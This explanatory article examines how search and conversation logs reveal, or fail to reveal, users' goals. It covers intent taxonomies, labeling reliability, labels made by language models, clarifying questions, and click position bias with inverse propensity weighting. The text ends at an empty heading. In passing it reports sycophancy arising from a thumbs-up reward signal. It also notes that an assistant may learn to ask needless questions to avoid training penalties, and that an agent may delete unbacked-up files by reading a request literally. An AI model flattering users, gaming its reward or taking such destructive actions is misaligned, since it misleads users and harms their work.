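# What Search and Browsing Logs Show and Hide About the Goals of People Who Use AI Assistants

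## What the logs record and what is meant by intent

When someone types a query, a search engine records the words, the results it returned, their order and what the person clicked. This record is called a search log, and search companies have long used their logs to improve their rankings. Developers of AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation, now use search logs and conversation logs to build assistants that can guess what people want. How well this can work depends on how much queries and clicks reveal about a person's purpose.

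*Mining Search and Browse Logs for Web Search* (Jiang, Pei and Li, 2013) sorts the contents of a search log into four kinds of information: the user (an internet address, a machine-generated ID), the query (its text and time), clicks (the page, the time, the position in the list) and the results shown, including advertisements. A clickstream is a time-ordered record of the pages a person opened and the links they followed. It comes from a browser plug-in or an internet provider and covers every site the person visits, but it usually lacks the search results they saw but didn't click.

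Commercial logs can be much richer than that. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), deciding which data Google must share with rivals after breaking competition law, described Google's Glue dataset as essentially a "super query log". It contains the query, the user's location and device type, everything that appeared on the results page (maps and images as well as links), clicks, pointer hovering, time spent on the page, and Google's spelling corrections. One component, Navboost, aggregates clicks on web results. Google trains it on 13 months of data from all its users, as much as Microsoft's Bing receives in over 17 years.

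Analysts split this stream into sessions, usually wherever a user does nothing for 30 minutes. This rule is crude, and Jiang and colleagues cite work in which a trained classifier that also compared the wording of neighbouring queries raised the precision of the splits from 70% to 92%.

### One log, three people

The following log is invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:02:10 | Query: "knee pain running" |
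| 19:02:25 | Click on result 1 |
| 19:02:45 | Return to the results page |
| 19:02:55 | Click on result 3 |
| 19:06:55 | Return to the results page |
| 19:07:20 | Query: "runner's knee exercises" |
| 19:08:30 | Query: "running shoes sale" |
| 19:08:50 | Click on an advertisement |

The log doesn't record dwell time, the time a person stays on a page before the next recorded action. An analyst calculates it by subtracting one timestamp from another, which gives 20 seconds for result 1 and four minutes for result 3. The user may have spent part of those four minutes away from the screen. The log also has no entry for abandonment, which means ending a search without clicking any result. An analyst infers it here because no click follows the second query.

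Suppose the user is a runner with a sore knee who wants to decide whether to start a race on Sunday. Result 1 is a clinic's booking page, so the runner leaves. Result 3 explains which kinds of knee pain are safe to run on, and takes four minutes to read. The previews on the exercise page all mention six-week programmes, which can't help before Sunday, so the runner clicks none of them. The runner's old shoes may be to blame, and an advertisement offers a cheap pair.

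The user could instead be a son whose mother has taken up jogging at 68. He finds result 1 too technical to pass on to her, reads result 3 closely so that he can explain it on the phone, notes down some exercises straight from the second results page, and looks for proper shoes for her. Or the user could be a journalist with healthy knees who is writing an article about running injuries. Result 1 is thin, but result 3 quotes a physiotherapist at length. The journalist runs the second search to check whether every site recommends the same exercises, and can tell from the results page without opening any of the sites. The journalist then clicks the advertisement to see whether shoe shops make medical promises.

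The three logs are identical to the second, but each person needs a different answer. The runner needs a verdict before Sunday, the son needs advice suited to an older beginner, and the journalist needs sources to quote.

If most people who type these words are runners with sore knees, the analyst's best guess is still the runner. But that guess depends on knowledge about those people that doesn't come from the log. If the eight lines are equally probable under each story, reading them doesn't change the odds between the stories.

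### Four things that "intent" can mean

*ORCAS-I* (2022), a collection of search queries with intent labels, points out that some researchers write "intent" and others "goal" for the same set of categories. These terms refer to at least four different things, and the knee-pain log provides different evidence about each.

The narrowest meaning of intent is the next action the person takes on the screen. After the query "knee pain running", it is a click on result 1. Search engines try to predict intent in this sense when they complete a half-typed query or suggest another one.

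Query intent is what a person wants from a single search, such as reaching a known site or learning a fact. The runner and the journalist start with roughly the same query intent, since both search "knee pain running" to find an explanation of knee pain. A search engine can serve them both well without any information about how their goals otherwise differ.

A task spans several queries. Yahoo's *Segmentation of Search Topics in Query Logs*, a patent application, includes a sample session of 17 queries in which one person looks into both hiking in San Francisco and car repairs. Yahoo calls each of these a "mission" and uses "goal" for one discrete need inside a mission, such as finding a hotel for a vacation. In the knee-pain log, the two queries about knees probably belong to the same task. The shoes are harder to place, because the person might want them as a remedy for the knee, or the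 word "running" might have reminded them of a separate errand.

Finally, the goal is the purpose in the person's life that the search serves, such as the race, the mother's knee or the article. It may span many sessions, and the person may never type it.

Logs directly record only actions, after they happen. Query intent, task and goal have to be inferred from those actions, and each is harder to infer than the one before. *Taking Search to Task* (Shah, White and colleagues, 2023) represents these levels as a tree, with actions at the bottom and the overall task or goal at the top. It treats moving from one action to the next, or breaking a known task into steps, as comparatively easy. Inferring the task from the actions is harder, because different tasks share the same steps and some actions happen outside the software. For example, a search engine has no record of a runner's conversation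 with a physiotherapist that morning. The search box adds to the difficulty by encouraging short phrases. People type the airport codes for a flight to Los Angeles but leave out the Wednesday meeting they have to get to.

Kilian and Elsweiler (2026) argue in *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* that categories of intent built from log data miss the task behind the query. They interviewed eight information clerks at Munich Airport, who hear the task as well as the question and have more than 120 years of combined experience, and collected 720 requests from the interviews. A question beginning "Where is ...?" sometimes called for a location and sometimes for walking directions, and the researchers needed to know the task to tell which. The requests are clerks' recollections from one airport, so they show that the same words can carry different requests but not how often this happens on the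 web.

Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues (2013), who all worked at Microsoft or Google and had no reason to undersell logs, write in *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* that "Logs cannot tell us people's intent, success, experience, attention, or beliefs". In one of their examples, the logs of an office communication system showed that people were more likely to answer the phone when their status read "busy", which looks like a mistake in the data. A survey found that busy people assumed a call must be important because the caller had phoned instead of emailing.

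A chat window gives people room to explain what they want. Someone who writes "my knee hurts, should I race on Sunday?" has stated their goal in the log. Many people don't explain this much, and Kilian and Elsweiler note that requests to chat assistants can still be ambiguous and lack the context of the task.

### How logs reach an assistant

Developers know all this but still have good reasons to use logs. Dumais and colleagues observe that a laboratory study typically covers tens or hundreds of people, while a log can cover tens or hundreds of millions, enough to study behaviour that fewer than one person in a hundred ever shows. The data is also cheap, because running the service already produces it. Logging doesn't require interrupting users with questions, which is convenient and also helps data quality, because people in a laboratory may try harder than usual to please the investigator,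 and in an interview they would never admit to some searches.

Logs reach an assistant by four main routes, the oldest of which is search. Many assistants turn a user's message into a query, send it to a search engine and write an answer from the results, a technique known as grounding. Whatever shaped the engine's ranking therefore shapes the answer. The court found that Google grounds its Gemini models with a system called FastSearch, which uses signals from a ranking model, RankEmbed, and that Google trains RankEmbed on search logs and scores from human raters. If enough people linger on result 3, it may become the page that Gemini draws on when somebody asks about knees. This can work without anyone knowing an individual's goal, because clicks from a large crowd tend to land on useful pages.

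The influence here is indirect. According to the same ruling, as of 2025 Google had not used clicks and queries in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, for its base Gemini models. It had considered doing so but decided the benefit was not worth the cost. Euronews (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Google began rolling out settings that let saved search history help train generative AI unless the user opts out.

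Logs can also supply a reward signal, a number that rates a model's output during training. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many repetitions, the model moves towards whatever the score measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure and discloses that one update to GPT-4o added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

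A thumbs-up is explicit feedback: the person meant to give an opinion. Most logged behaviour is implicit feedback, which developers read as a judgement although nobody asked for one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) sets out the difficulty for the case of a user copying an answer. Let Y\* be 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if the user acts to give feedback and 0 if not. The log contains only Y, which is 1 if the user copied the answer, and the paper assumes that

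Y = Y\* × T.

So if a user doesn't copy an answer, they may have disliked it, or they may have liked it and read it on the screen. The formula also assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike, but the journalist might well copy one to quote as an example of bad advice.

Other developers take the reward from what users write next. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a language model reads conversations with a coding assistant and labels each user reply as approval or disapproval of the previous round. Restating a requirement in other words counts as an implicit rejection. The model also records whether the user's verdict was fair. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, also trains on its users' behaviour. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on logs to play the user, including private thoughts and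 ratings, and then has this simulated user score the assistant. The simulated user's rewards worked as well as those from a separate judge model and needed less than half the computing power for that stage of training. However, chat logs don't contain people's unspoken reactions, so the simulated reactions are guesses, and the assistant learns from those guesses.

A third use of logs is as examples for a model to imitate. The model learns, without any score, to produce the action that a person took in the same situation. *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. A spokesperson quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) said that models meant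 to operate computers "need real examples of how people actually use them". That is hard to dispute for tasks like finding the right item in a dropdown menu. But such a model learns only which action comes next. Trained on the knee-pain log, it would learn that a search for exercises leads to a search for cheap shoes, but it would have no information about whether the shoes helped anyone.

The last route involves no training. An assistant can read a user's history when it answers, as text alongside the question. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a feature that connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. The feature is off by default, according to Engadget's *Gemini can now pull context the rest of your Google apps*. Google's *Personal Intelligence* page explains that Gemini checks whether anything in the connected apps could help with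 the prompt, and tries to mention what it used so that the user can verify it.

A wrong guess about the goal does the most direct harm here, because errors about one person can't be averaged out across many users. Suppose the owner of the knee-pain log asks a week later for ideas for an active weekend. An assistant that has read the log might avoid suggesting hills, which would help the runner but needlessly limit the options for the journalist, who has no knee pain. The history can also include someone else's activity when people share a device, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*.

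## What can be read from the words of a query

Researchers who infer intent from a query's wording mostly use three classes from Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), which grew out of work at AltaVista, an early search engine. In a navigational search, the person wants to reach a particular site. Someone who types "Greyhound Bus" probably wants the bus company's home page. In an informational search, the person wants to read something they assume is on one or more web pages. In a transactional search, they want to do something on a site, such as shop or download a file.

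In the knee-pain log, "knee pain running" is informational whether the runner, the son or the journalist typed it. "Running shoes sale" is transactional if the runner wants to order shoes online. But Broder would count it as probably informational if the runner plans to buy them in a shop, and the journalist isn't buying anything. So a query's class can depend on facts about the person that aren't in its words, and even the correct class doesn't identify the person's goal.

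Broder estimated how common each class was in two ways. Between June and November 2001, he used a pop-up window to ask random AltaVista users what they were trying to do. About one in ten responded, which gave 3,190 usable returns. He also read 400 queries from AltaVista's log and judged the class of each.

Later studies arrived at very different shares. Rose and Levinson (2004) studied about 1,500 AltaVista queries, and their labellers could also see what each person clicked, according to the review in Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach's *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012). For *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries* (2008), Jansen, Booth and Spink wrote a program that sorted over 1.5 million queries by fixed rules. For *ORCAS-I*, two specialists labelled 1,000 Bing queries.

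| Study | Navigational | Informational | Transactional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broder, survey | 24.5% | 39% (estimate) | 36% (estimate) |
| Broder, log | 20% | 48% | 30% |
| Rose and Levinson | 11–15% | 61–63% | 21–27% |
| Jansen and colleagues | about 10% | over 80% | about 10% |
| *ORCAS-I* | 17.1% | 78.6% | 4.3% |

Broder's two estimates are fairly close, but that doesn't show that the labels on the 400 queries were right. If a judge mislabels ten navigational queries as informational and ten informational queries as navigational, the totals stay the same. The survey was an imperfect check too, because Broder couldn't find a simple question that separated informational from transactional searches. The 36% instead comes from reading 200 of the queries alongside the searchers' descriptions of what they wanted. Broder acknowledged the weakness of the log figures, writing that inferring intent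 from a query is "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

Results differ between studies partly because the definitions changed. Broder gives "Don Knuth", the name of a computer scientist, as an example of a navigational query. Rose and Levinson thought that most searches for people were not navigational, since a celebrity's name leads to many fan and media sites. *Survey and evaluation of query intent detection methods* (Brenes, Gayo-Avello and Pérez-González, 2009) reports that the rules of Jansen and colleagues went back to treating names of people as navigational, along with company names, web addresses and queries of fewer than three words. *ORCAS-I* dropped the length rule because 35% of its queries are that short, including searches like "allergic rhinitis". It also moved many searches for lyrics and recipes from the transactional class, where Jansen's rules put them,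 to the informational class.

The informational class is especially sensitive to such choices because Broder's log analysis, Jansen's program and *ORCAS-I* all put into it whatever didn't fit the other two classes, so it grows when either of those is defined more narrowly. We can't say exactly how much of the rise from 48% to 80% came about this way, because the search engines, years and methods changed too. For instance, Rose and Levinson used the same engine as Broder but looked only at the first query of each session.

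Jansen's program matched hand labels on 74% of a sample of 400 queries. If 80% of the sample was informational, simply labeling every query informational would have done better.

### Judges can agree and still be wrong

Researchers train and test automatic classifiers on labels that people assigned by hand, so these labels need to be reliable and valid. A label is reliable if different judges assign the same one, and valid if it matches the searcher's real intent. Most studies measure only reliability, because researchers can rarely ask the searcher.

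Suppose two judges read the same 100 queries, and each labels 50 of them transactional and 50 informational. They give the same label to 90. Judges who picked labels by tossing a coin would agree on about 50, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 90 of 100 queries and would agree on 50 by chance, κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose someone then asks the 100 searchers what they wanted, and finds that 20 of the 50 queries the first judge labelled transactional came from people who only wanted to read reviews, while 20 of the 50 labelled informational came from people who wanted to buy something. The judge's labels match the searchers' answers on 60 queries, so κ is only 0.2. The two judges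 may have agreed so well because both treated every product name as a sign that the searcher wanted to buy.

*Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden et al., 2013) compared real searchers' labels for their own queries with those of outside judges. The researchers asked 11 academic colleagues to install a browser plug-in that recorded their Google queries. The colleagues labelled 605 of their own queries, each within 48 hours of typing it, and four of the researchers then labelled the same queries.

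| What the label describes | Judge against judge (κ) | Judge against searcher (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Whether location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Format wanted (image, video, map, text) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Whether time matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Source authority | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Broder's three classes | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| How specific the wanted results are | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The judges could tell moderately well what a query was about and whether the searcher's location mattered, but they did little better than chance on Broder's classes. In the row on time, as in the invented example, the judges agreed with each other far more than with the searchers. The queries often lacked the relevant words. Searchers wanted images for 33 queries, such as "photosynthesis", but none contained a word like "image" or "picture". Only 2 of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive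 contained a word about time.

Eleven academics are a small and unusual sample, and other people's queries might be easier to interpret. But the judges were the searchers' colleagues, and a stranger would know less about what the searchers were likely to want.

The specialists who labelled queries for *ORCAS-I* reached a kappa of 0.82, much higher than Verberne's judges did. But kappa measures only how much the specialists agreed with each other, and they couldn't compare their labels with the searchers' own because the dataset contains no user IDs. When a query was unclear, they also looked at the page the person had clicked. The project's automatic rules found 73% of the navigational queries when they could use the clicked addresses and 35% when they had only the words.

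Asking searchers what they wanted doesn't fully settle the goal of a query either. Lewandowski and colleagues had two crowd workers, people paid for small online tasks, label each of 49,919 queries from the German search portal T-Online. The navigational share was 27% if both workers had to choose that label and 42% if one was enough. The transactional share was 11% and 39% under the same two rules. The researchers then surveyed 549 people who had just typed one of these queries. Only 11% of the answers matched the workers' labels exactly, although people could choose several classes, which makes an exact match harder.

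More than half of the searchers' answers also failed a plausibility check. An answer could fail if, for example, someone typed "Facebook.com" but did not say that they had a particular website in mind. Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that neither the workers nor the searchers gave satisfactory labels, and suspected that many people had misunderstood the questions. That is quite likely, but the check is valid only if intent can be read from the words of a query, which is in doubt. Someone who types "Facebook.com" might want to find out whether the site is down.

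Judges can disagree about a searcher's goal even when they see more than a single query. In *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For*, Yu, Limock and Dietze (2022) gave two annotators all the queries and clicks from each mission, a task that sometimes lasted several days. The annotators agreed on one of Broder's classes for 913 of 1,378 missions, or 66%. When two judges choose different classes, at least one of them must be wrong, so judges who often disagree can't both be highly accurate.

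Yu and colleagues excluded the other 465 missions from the data they used to train and test classifiers. Their best classifier was right about 69% of the time on the remaining missions, compared with 50% for calling every mission informational. This shows that behaviour carries some information about the class. But the excluded missions were the ones people found hardest to classify, so the score would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

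### What many searchers want from the same words

In all of these studies, a judge assigns an intent to one person's search. Logs are more useful for learning what people in general want when they type a certain query. *Inferring Query Intent from Reformulations and Clicks* (Radlinski, Szummer and Craswell, 2010) did this with many millions of queries from a commercial search engine.

The method starts with a query such as "house". It collects the reformulations that people most often type within the next ten minutes, and then the most common reformulations of those. It links queries that lead people to click on the same pages, and drops queries with too few links. A clustering algorithm then sorts the rest into groups. "House plans" and "home plans" fall into one group, and "house md" and "hugh laurie", a television series and its star, fall into another.

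The method also estimates how popular each meaning is. If 30% of the observed rewordings of "house" are "house plans", then "house plans" gets a weight of 0.3. The method then divides each rewording's weight among its own rewordings in the same way, and adds up the weights in each group to estimate the group's popularity.

Radlinski and colleagues compared the groups with guesses by editors at TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems. The editors had guessed that people who search for "physical therapists" want to know about training, licensing and skills. In the logs, the second most popular group was about salaries, which the editors hadn't mentioned. For "juvenile delinquency", the editors expected interest in crime rates and punishments, but users more often looked for causes and prevention.

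The researchers concluded that their method finds more complete intents than expert judges do, and the people who wrote topics for TREC in 2009 used its output as a starting point. The published comparison covers only four queries, and nobody asked the searchers what they had wanted. Still, users did type the salary searches, and an editor probably couldn't have guessed how popular they were from the words "physical therapists" alone. The method fails when a query is too rare. Of the 50 TREC queries, 7 had no usable reformulations in the log.

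When the method works, it estimates the share of users who have each goal. Suppose it shows that 60% of the people who search "knee pain running" want exercises, 25% want a diagnosis and 15% want shoes. A search engine can use this to place a good page for each need near the top, but the percentages don't identify which need the next person has. Always guessing exercises would be wrong for 40% of people. A larger log would make the percentages more precise without reducing that error. Only evidence about the next person, such as their earlier queries, can improve the guess about them.

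The distribution comes from people who typed another query, so it may understate needs that the first results page meets. People in the same group can also have different goals, as in the knee-pain log.

For many uses, it is enough to estimate the probability of each intent a query might have. Jansen and colleagues attributed most of their program's errors to queries with vague or multiple intents, and recommended that future classifiers assign probabilities instead of a single class.

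### Labels made by language models

Language models can label queries and conversations far more cheaply than people can. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, Shah, White and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 1,000 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and asked it to propose categories of intent. After the researchers made some edits, the five categories were information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure. GPT-4 and human annotators then sorted another 124 conversations into these categories.

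The kappa was 0.76 between two of the annotators and 0.72 between GPT-4 and the majority of three annotators. GPT-4 labelled the conversations five times, and agreement among the five sets of labels was 0.85 on a version of kappa for more than two sets.

Shah and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when the same model creates and applies the categories. In a second experiment, GPT-4 sorted almost 17,000 search queries and chat requests and never used the label "Other", which the researchers took as a sign that the categories covered everything. But if GPT-4 tends to misread requests for emotional support as requests for information, it will leave emotional support out of the categories and then file those requests under information retrieval. The mistake won't show up as requests labeled "Other".

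Their remedy is to have people revise the categories and label some of the data independently. This can expose categories that are confusing or don't fit the text, but it is less helpful for finding out what users wanted. At first the annotators agreed on only 3 conversations out of 10, mostly because they were guessing why the user had asked. One annotator would label a question about whether Washington state has an income tax as "learning", assuming the user was studying the subject. Disagreement fell to 20% after the researchers clarified the categories and advised against such guesses. So reliability rose partly because the annotators stopped trying to label the user's purpose.

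The same disagreement arose with GPT-4, which chose "information retrieval" for 12 conversations that people had labelled "learning". Shah and colleagues preferred GPT-4's labels because they found them more consistent and less speculative, but acknowledged that they had no ground truth because they couldn't ask the users. Avoiding speculation is sensible if the label is meant to describe only the text. But consistency doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a model could make the same mistake every time. A newer model might make better guesses, but nobody could check them without the users' own answers.

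### Asking, and looking around

A search engine can also ask people what they want. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied a Bing feature that shows a question above the results, with up to five answers to click. The data covers 74.6 million showings. Two questions about the person's task, "What are you trying to do?" and "Who are you shopping for?", drew far more clicks than "What would you like to know about ...?", which fits almost any query. Asking "Who are you shopping for?" would separate the son in the knee-pain example from the runner.

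People also answered clarifying questions more often when they had typed a longer query or a full question. Ambiguous queries, which have several unrelated meanings, drew about half as many clicks as queries about one subject with several aspects, even though ambiguous queries would seem to need clarification most. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning usually dominates and the top result already covers it, so most people skip the question.

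These click rates measure people's willingness to answer, but don't by themselves show that the answers led to better results. The buttons also list only the purposes the search engine has guessed, so a person with a different purpose can't state it by clicking. An assistant in a chat window can ask an open question instead, but every question takes the user's time, and an assistant may learn to ask unnecessary questions if doing so helps it avoid penalties in training.

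An agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks with software, can sometimes find information missing from a request without asking the user. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested this in *Implicit Intelligence* with 205 scenarios based on actions that an iPhone can perform. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user doesn't say to keep files that have no backup, because any reasonable person would assume that. An agent that deletes the largest old files follows the request literally but may destroy irreplaceable work. The agent can avoid this by checking for backups first.

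The best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. This figure doesn't measure how often agents succeed on everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, which removed both the easy cases and the impossible ones. The models they tested in early 2026 also have stronger successors.

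The unstated requirements came from scenarios that a language model drafted and a researcher revised, not from users. Two experts checked that people would generally share the expectations, and a scenario was kept only if all the reviewers agreed. That makes the requirements reliable, and for something like backups they are probably valid too. The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence of what a user wants when people's wishes differ. For example, a user may know that a file has no backup and want it deleted.

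## Clicks and the order in which results are shown

The person in the knee-pain log clicked results 1 and 3 but not result 2. They may never have looked at result 2, and may have clicked result 1 only because it came first, so the clicks may not show which results they preferred. They also chose before reading either page, based on the snippets, which are short previews with a title, an address and a line or two of text.

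People tend to click higher-placed results, whatever their quality, because they see them first. This is called position bias. A ranking model trained on raw clicks will partly learn to reproduce the order the search engine already used.

### Swapping the results in secret

The top result might get the most clicks simply because search engines usually put the best page first. To separate the effect of a page's quality from that of its position, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they searched with Google. Every student answered the same ten questions. Five were navigational, such as finding the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and five were informational, such as finding the location of New York's tallest mountain.

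The first phase had 34 participants, 29 of whom gave full eye-tracking data. They looked at the first and second snippets almost equally often but clicked the first far more.

For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students and altered Google's results pages before they reached the browser. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected any manipulation. The eye tracker worked for 16 of them, six in the normal group and five in each of the others. Separate judges then ranked the snippets by how promising they looked.

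The students responded to quality. The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal group and 4.03 in the reversed group, so they went further down the page when the good results were there. But they also favoured the top position. The table shows click rates calculated from the study's counts.

| Order shown | Snippet the judges preferred | Results pages | Clicked top result | Clicked second result |
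|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Top | 36 | 56% | 6% |
| Normal | Second | 20 | 35% | 20% |
| Swapped | Top | 28 | 57% | 7% |
| Swapped | Second | 36 | 33% | 25% |
| Both groups | Neither | 79 | 25% | 5% |

Even when the judges preferred the second snippet, students clicked the top one more often. When the judges saw no difference, the top result got five times as many clicks. These figures are rough because they come from so few people. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), an extended version of the study, reports that if position made no difference, a gap as large as the one in either group would arise about three times in 1,000. But that calculation treats each results page as independent, even though each student contributed many.

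The researchers attributed the extra clicks to trust bias, meaning that people click the top result partly because they trust the search engine to have put the best page there. This is plausible but may not account for all of the extra clicks. In the first phase, students who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. The rest of the time, they could have clicked the top result because it looked good enough, without any view about Google's ranking.

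Clicks also depend on what else is on the page. In the reversed group, students clicked snippets that the judges had ranked lower, at 2.45 on average against 2.10 in the normal group (1 is the best rank). A clicked result is therefore probably the one that looked best among those the person noticed, and it could still be a poor result.

### Clicks as comparisons

The researchers addressed this by treating a click as a comparison. If someone clicks a result, they infer that the person prefers it to every higher result that the person didn't click. People mostly read from the top down, so they probably saw those results and passed over them. In the knee-pain log, the click on result 3 implies that it looked better than result 2. The rule doesn't rank result 1 against result 3, because the person clicked both.

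In the first phase, 80.8% of these inferred preferences matched a judge's preference. Guessing would have matched 50%, and two judges agreed 89.5% of the time. Accuracy stayed similar when the researchers changed the order of the results, at 79.6% in the swapped group and 83.0% in the reversed group.

Other rules that sound just as sensible did worse. One ranks results clicked later above those clicked earlier, on the assumption that people keep clicking until they find what they need. This would put result 3 above result 1 in the knee-pain log. In the second phase it matched the judges' ranking of snippets only 46.9% of the time, about what chance would produce. Another rule ranks a clicked result above the unclicked one just below it. This scored 84.1% in the first phase, but Joachims and colleagues point out that someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would have scored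 62.4%. Google's first result is usually better than its second, so any rule that favours the existing order will look accurate.

The rule about skipped results avoids this problem, but it can only produce preferences that favor a lower result over a higher one, so the top result can never win a comparison. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that models trained on such preferences tend to reverse the ranking unless engineers add further rules.

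The comparisons are also limited to the few results a person looks at. The 2007 version of the Cornell study extended them by using reformulated queries. If someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result, the researchers infer that the clicked page would have been better for "oed" than the first two results shown for that query. These inferences matched the judges' rankings 84.5% of the time. However, the researchers knew which queries belonged together because they had set the questions, whereas a search engine has to guess.

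### Dividing by the chance of being seen

A different approach keeps all the clicks but gives them unequal weight. It starts from the examination model, which assumes that people click a result if they see it and find it attractive:

P(click) = P(seen at this rank) × P(attractive once seen)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for copied answers. A missing click could mean that the person saw the result and rejected it, or that they never saw it.

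Suppose a search engine shows a mediocre page at rank 1 and a better one at rank 3.

| | Result at rank 1 | Result at rank 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being seen | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of being attractive once seen | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a click | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Click probability divided by viewing probability | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 1,000 searches, the worse result gets 270 clicks at rank 1 and the better one gets 180 at rank 3, so a model trained on these counts would keep the worse result on top. To correct this, the training procedure multiplies each click by 1/P(seen). A click at rank 1 then counts as 1.11 and a click at rank 3 as 3.33, so the totals become 300 and 600 and the better result ranks first. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability of being seen.

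The method doesn't require knowing which results each person saw. Let p be the probability that a person sees a result, and a the probability that they find it attractive once they see it. A click then happens with probability p × a. Each click counts as 1/p, so the average value per search is (1/p) × p × a = a, and p cancels out. The same query doesn't have to recur either, because in this model p depends only on the result's rank. This helps with logs like those from the first phase of the Cornell study, where 70% of the queries occurred only once.

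The method can also cope with some mistaken clicks. Let ε₊ be the probability that someone who sees a relevant result clicks it, and ε₋ the same probability for an irrelevant result. If r is 1 for a relevant result and 0 for an irrelevant one, the average weighted click is

ε₋ + (ε₊ − ε₋) × r

As long as ε₊ is larger than ε₋, relevant results score higher on average, and enough data will reveal the best ranking. In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, corrected clicks still produced better rankings than raw clicks when about 60% of all clicks were on irrelevant results. But the formula assumes that all irrelevant results are equally likely to draw a mistaken click. A page with a misleading headline will draw more mistaken clicks than other irrelevant pages, and extra data won't correct the resulting error.

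### Finding the viewing probabilities

Search engines can't usually track people's eyes, so engineers estimate the viewing probabilities by moving results. For a random sample of searches, they might swap the results at ranks 1 and 3. The pages themselves stay the same, so under the model any change in their click rates comes from their new positions. In the example, the mediocre page's click rate would fall from 0.27 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so people see rank 3 a third as often as rank 1. This ratio is enough for the correction, because multiplying every viewing probability by the same number doesn't change which result comes out ahead.

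Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel tested correcting clicks for position on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one at a random position among the first 21. They estimated from these swaps that the probability of a result being viewed fell with position, to about 12% of its value at the top. They then trained one ranking on corrected clicks and another on raw clicks, and compared them by interleaving, which mixes two rankings on one page and counts the clicks on results from each. The corrected ranking won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is good evidence that training on corrected clicks favors results people are more likely to click. It can't show that those results were more useful, because the test also used clicks to measure success.

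Underestimating the probability that people see a result does more damage than overestimating it. Overestimating a small probability makes the correction too weak, but at worst the ranking is about as bad as it would have been with raw clicks. Suppose engineers think that people see rank 3 with probability 0.45, when the true figure is 0.3. The better page then scores 0.18 / 0.45 = 0.4, which is too low but still above the mediocre page's 0.3.

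Suppose the page at rank 3 is a poor one, attractive to only 15% of the people who see it. Its click rate is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. If engineers estimate the viewing probability at 0.1, the poor page scores 0.045 / 0.1 = 0.45 and overtakes the mediocre page. In the researchers' simulations, too, overestimating small probabilities was tolerable, but underestimating them could do harm.

If people see a position once in 100 searches, a single click there counts as 100, so a few accidental clicks can distort a small dataset even when the viewing probability is correct. In the simulations, raw clicks did better than corrected clicks when data was scarce. A common compromise is to set a minimum viewing probability, which leaves some position bias but limits how much any one click counts.

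Random swaps give some users a worse page, so companies have a reason to avoid them. But if results never move, clicks alone can't separate the effects of position and quality. The click rates of 0.27 and 0.18 would also occur if people saw each result with probability 0.9 and found them attractive with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, in which case the result at rank 1 would be the better one.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out when a result's relevance can be separated from the effect of its position in a design common in industry, which uses one neural network to estimate each. Either some results must appear at more than one rank, or results with similar features must appear at different ranks. These overlaps must also link all the ranks, directly or through other ranks.

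They also investigated an earlier report that such models got worse when they learned from clicks on a better search engine's results. They found that a good existing ranking does no harm if the model of clicking is exactly right. If the model is somewhat wrong, the existing ranking can amplify its errors, particularly errors related to where results appear. No model describes clicking perfectly, so this is a practical concern for any company whose search engine already works well.

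### Different people, different habits

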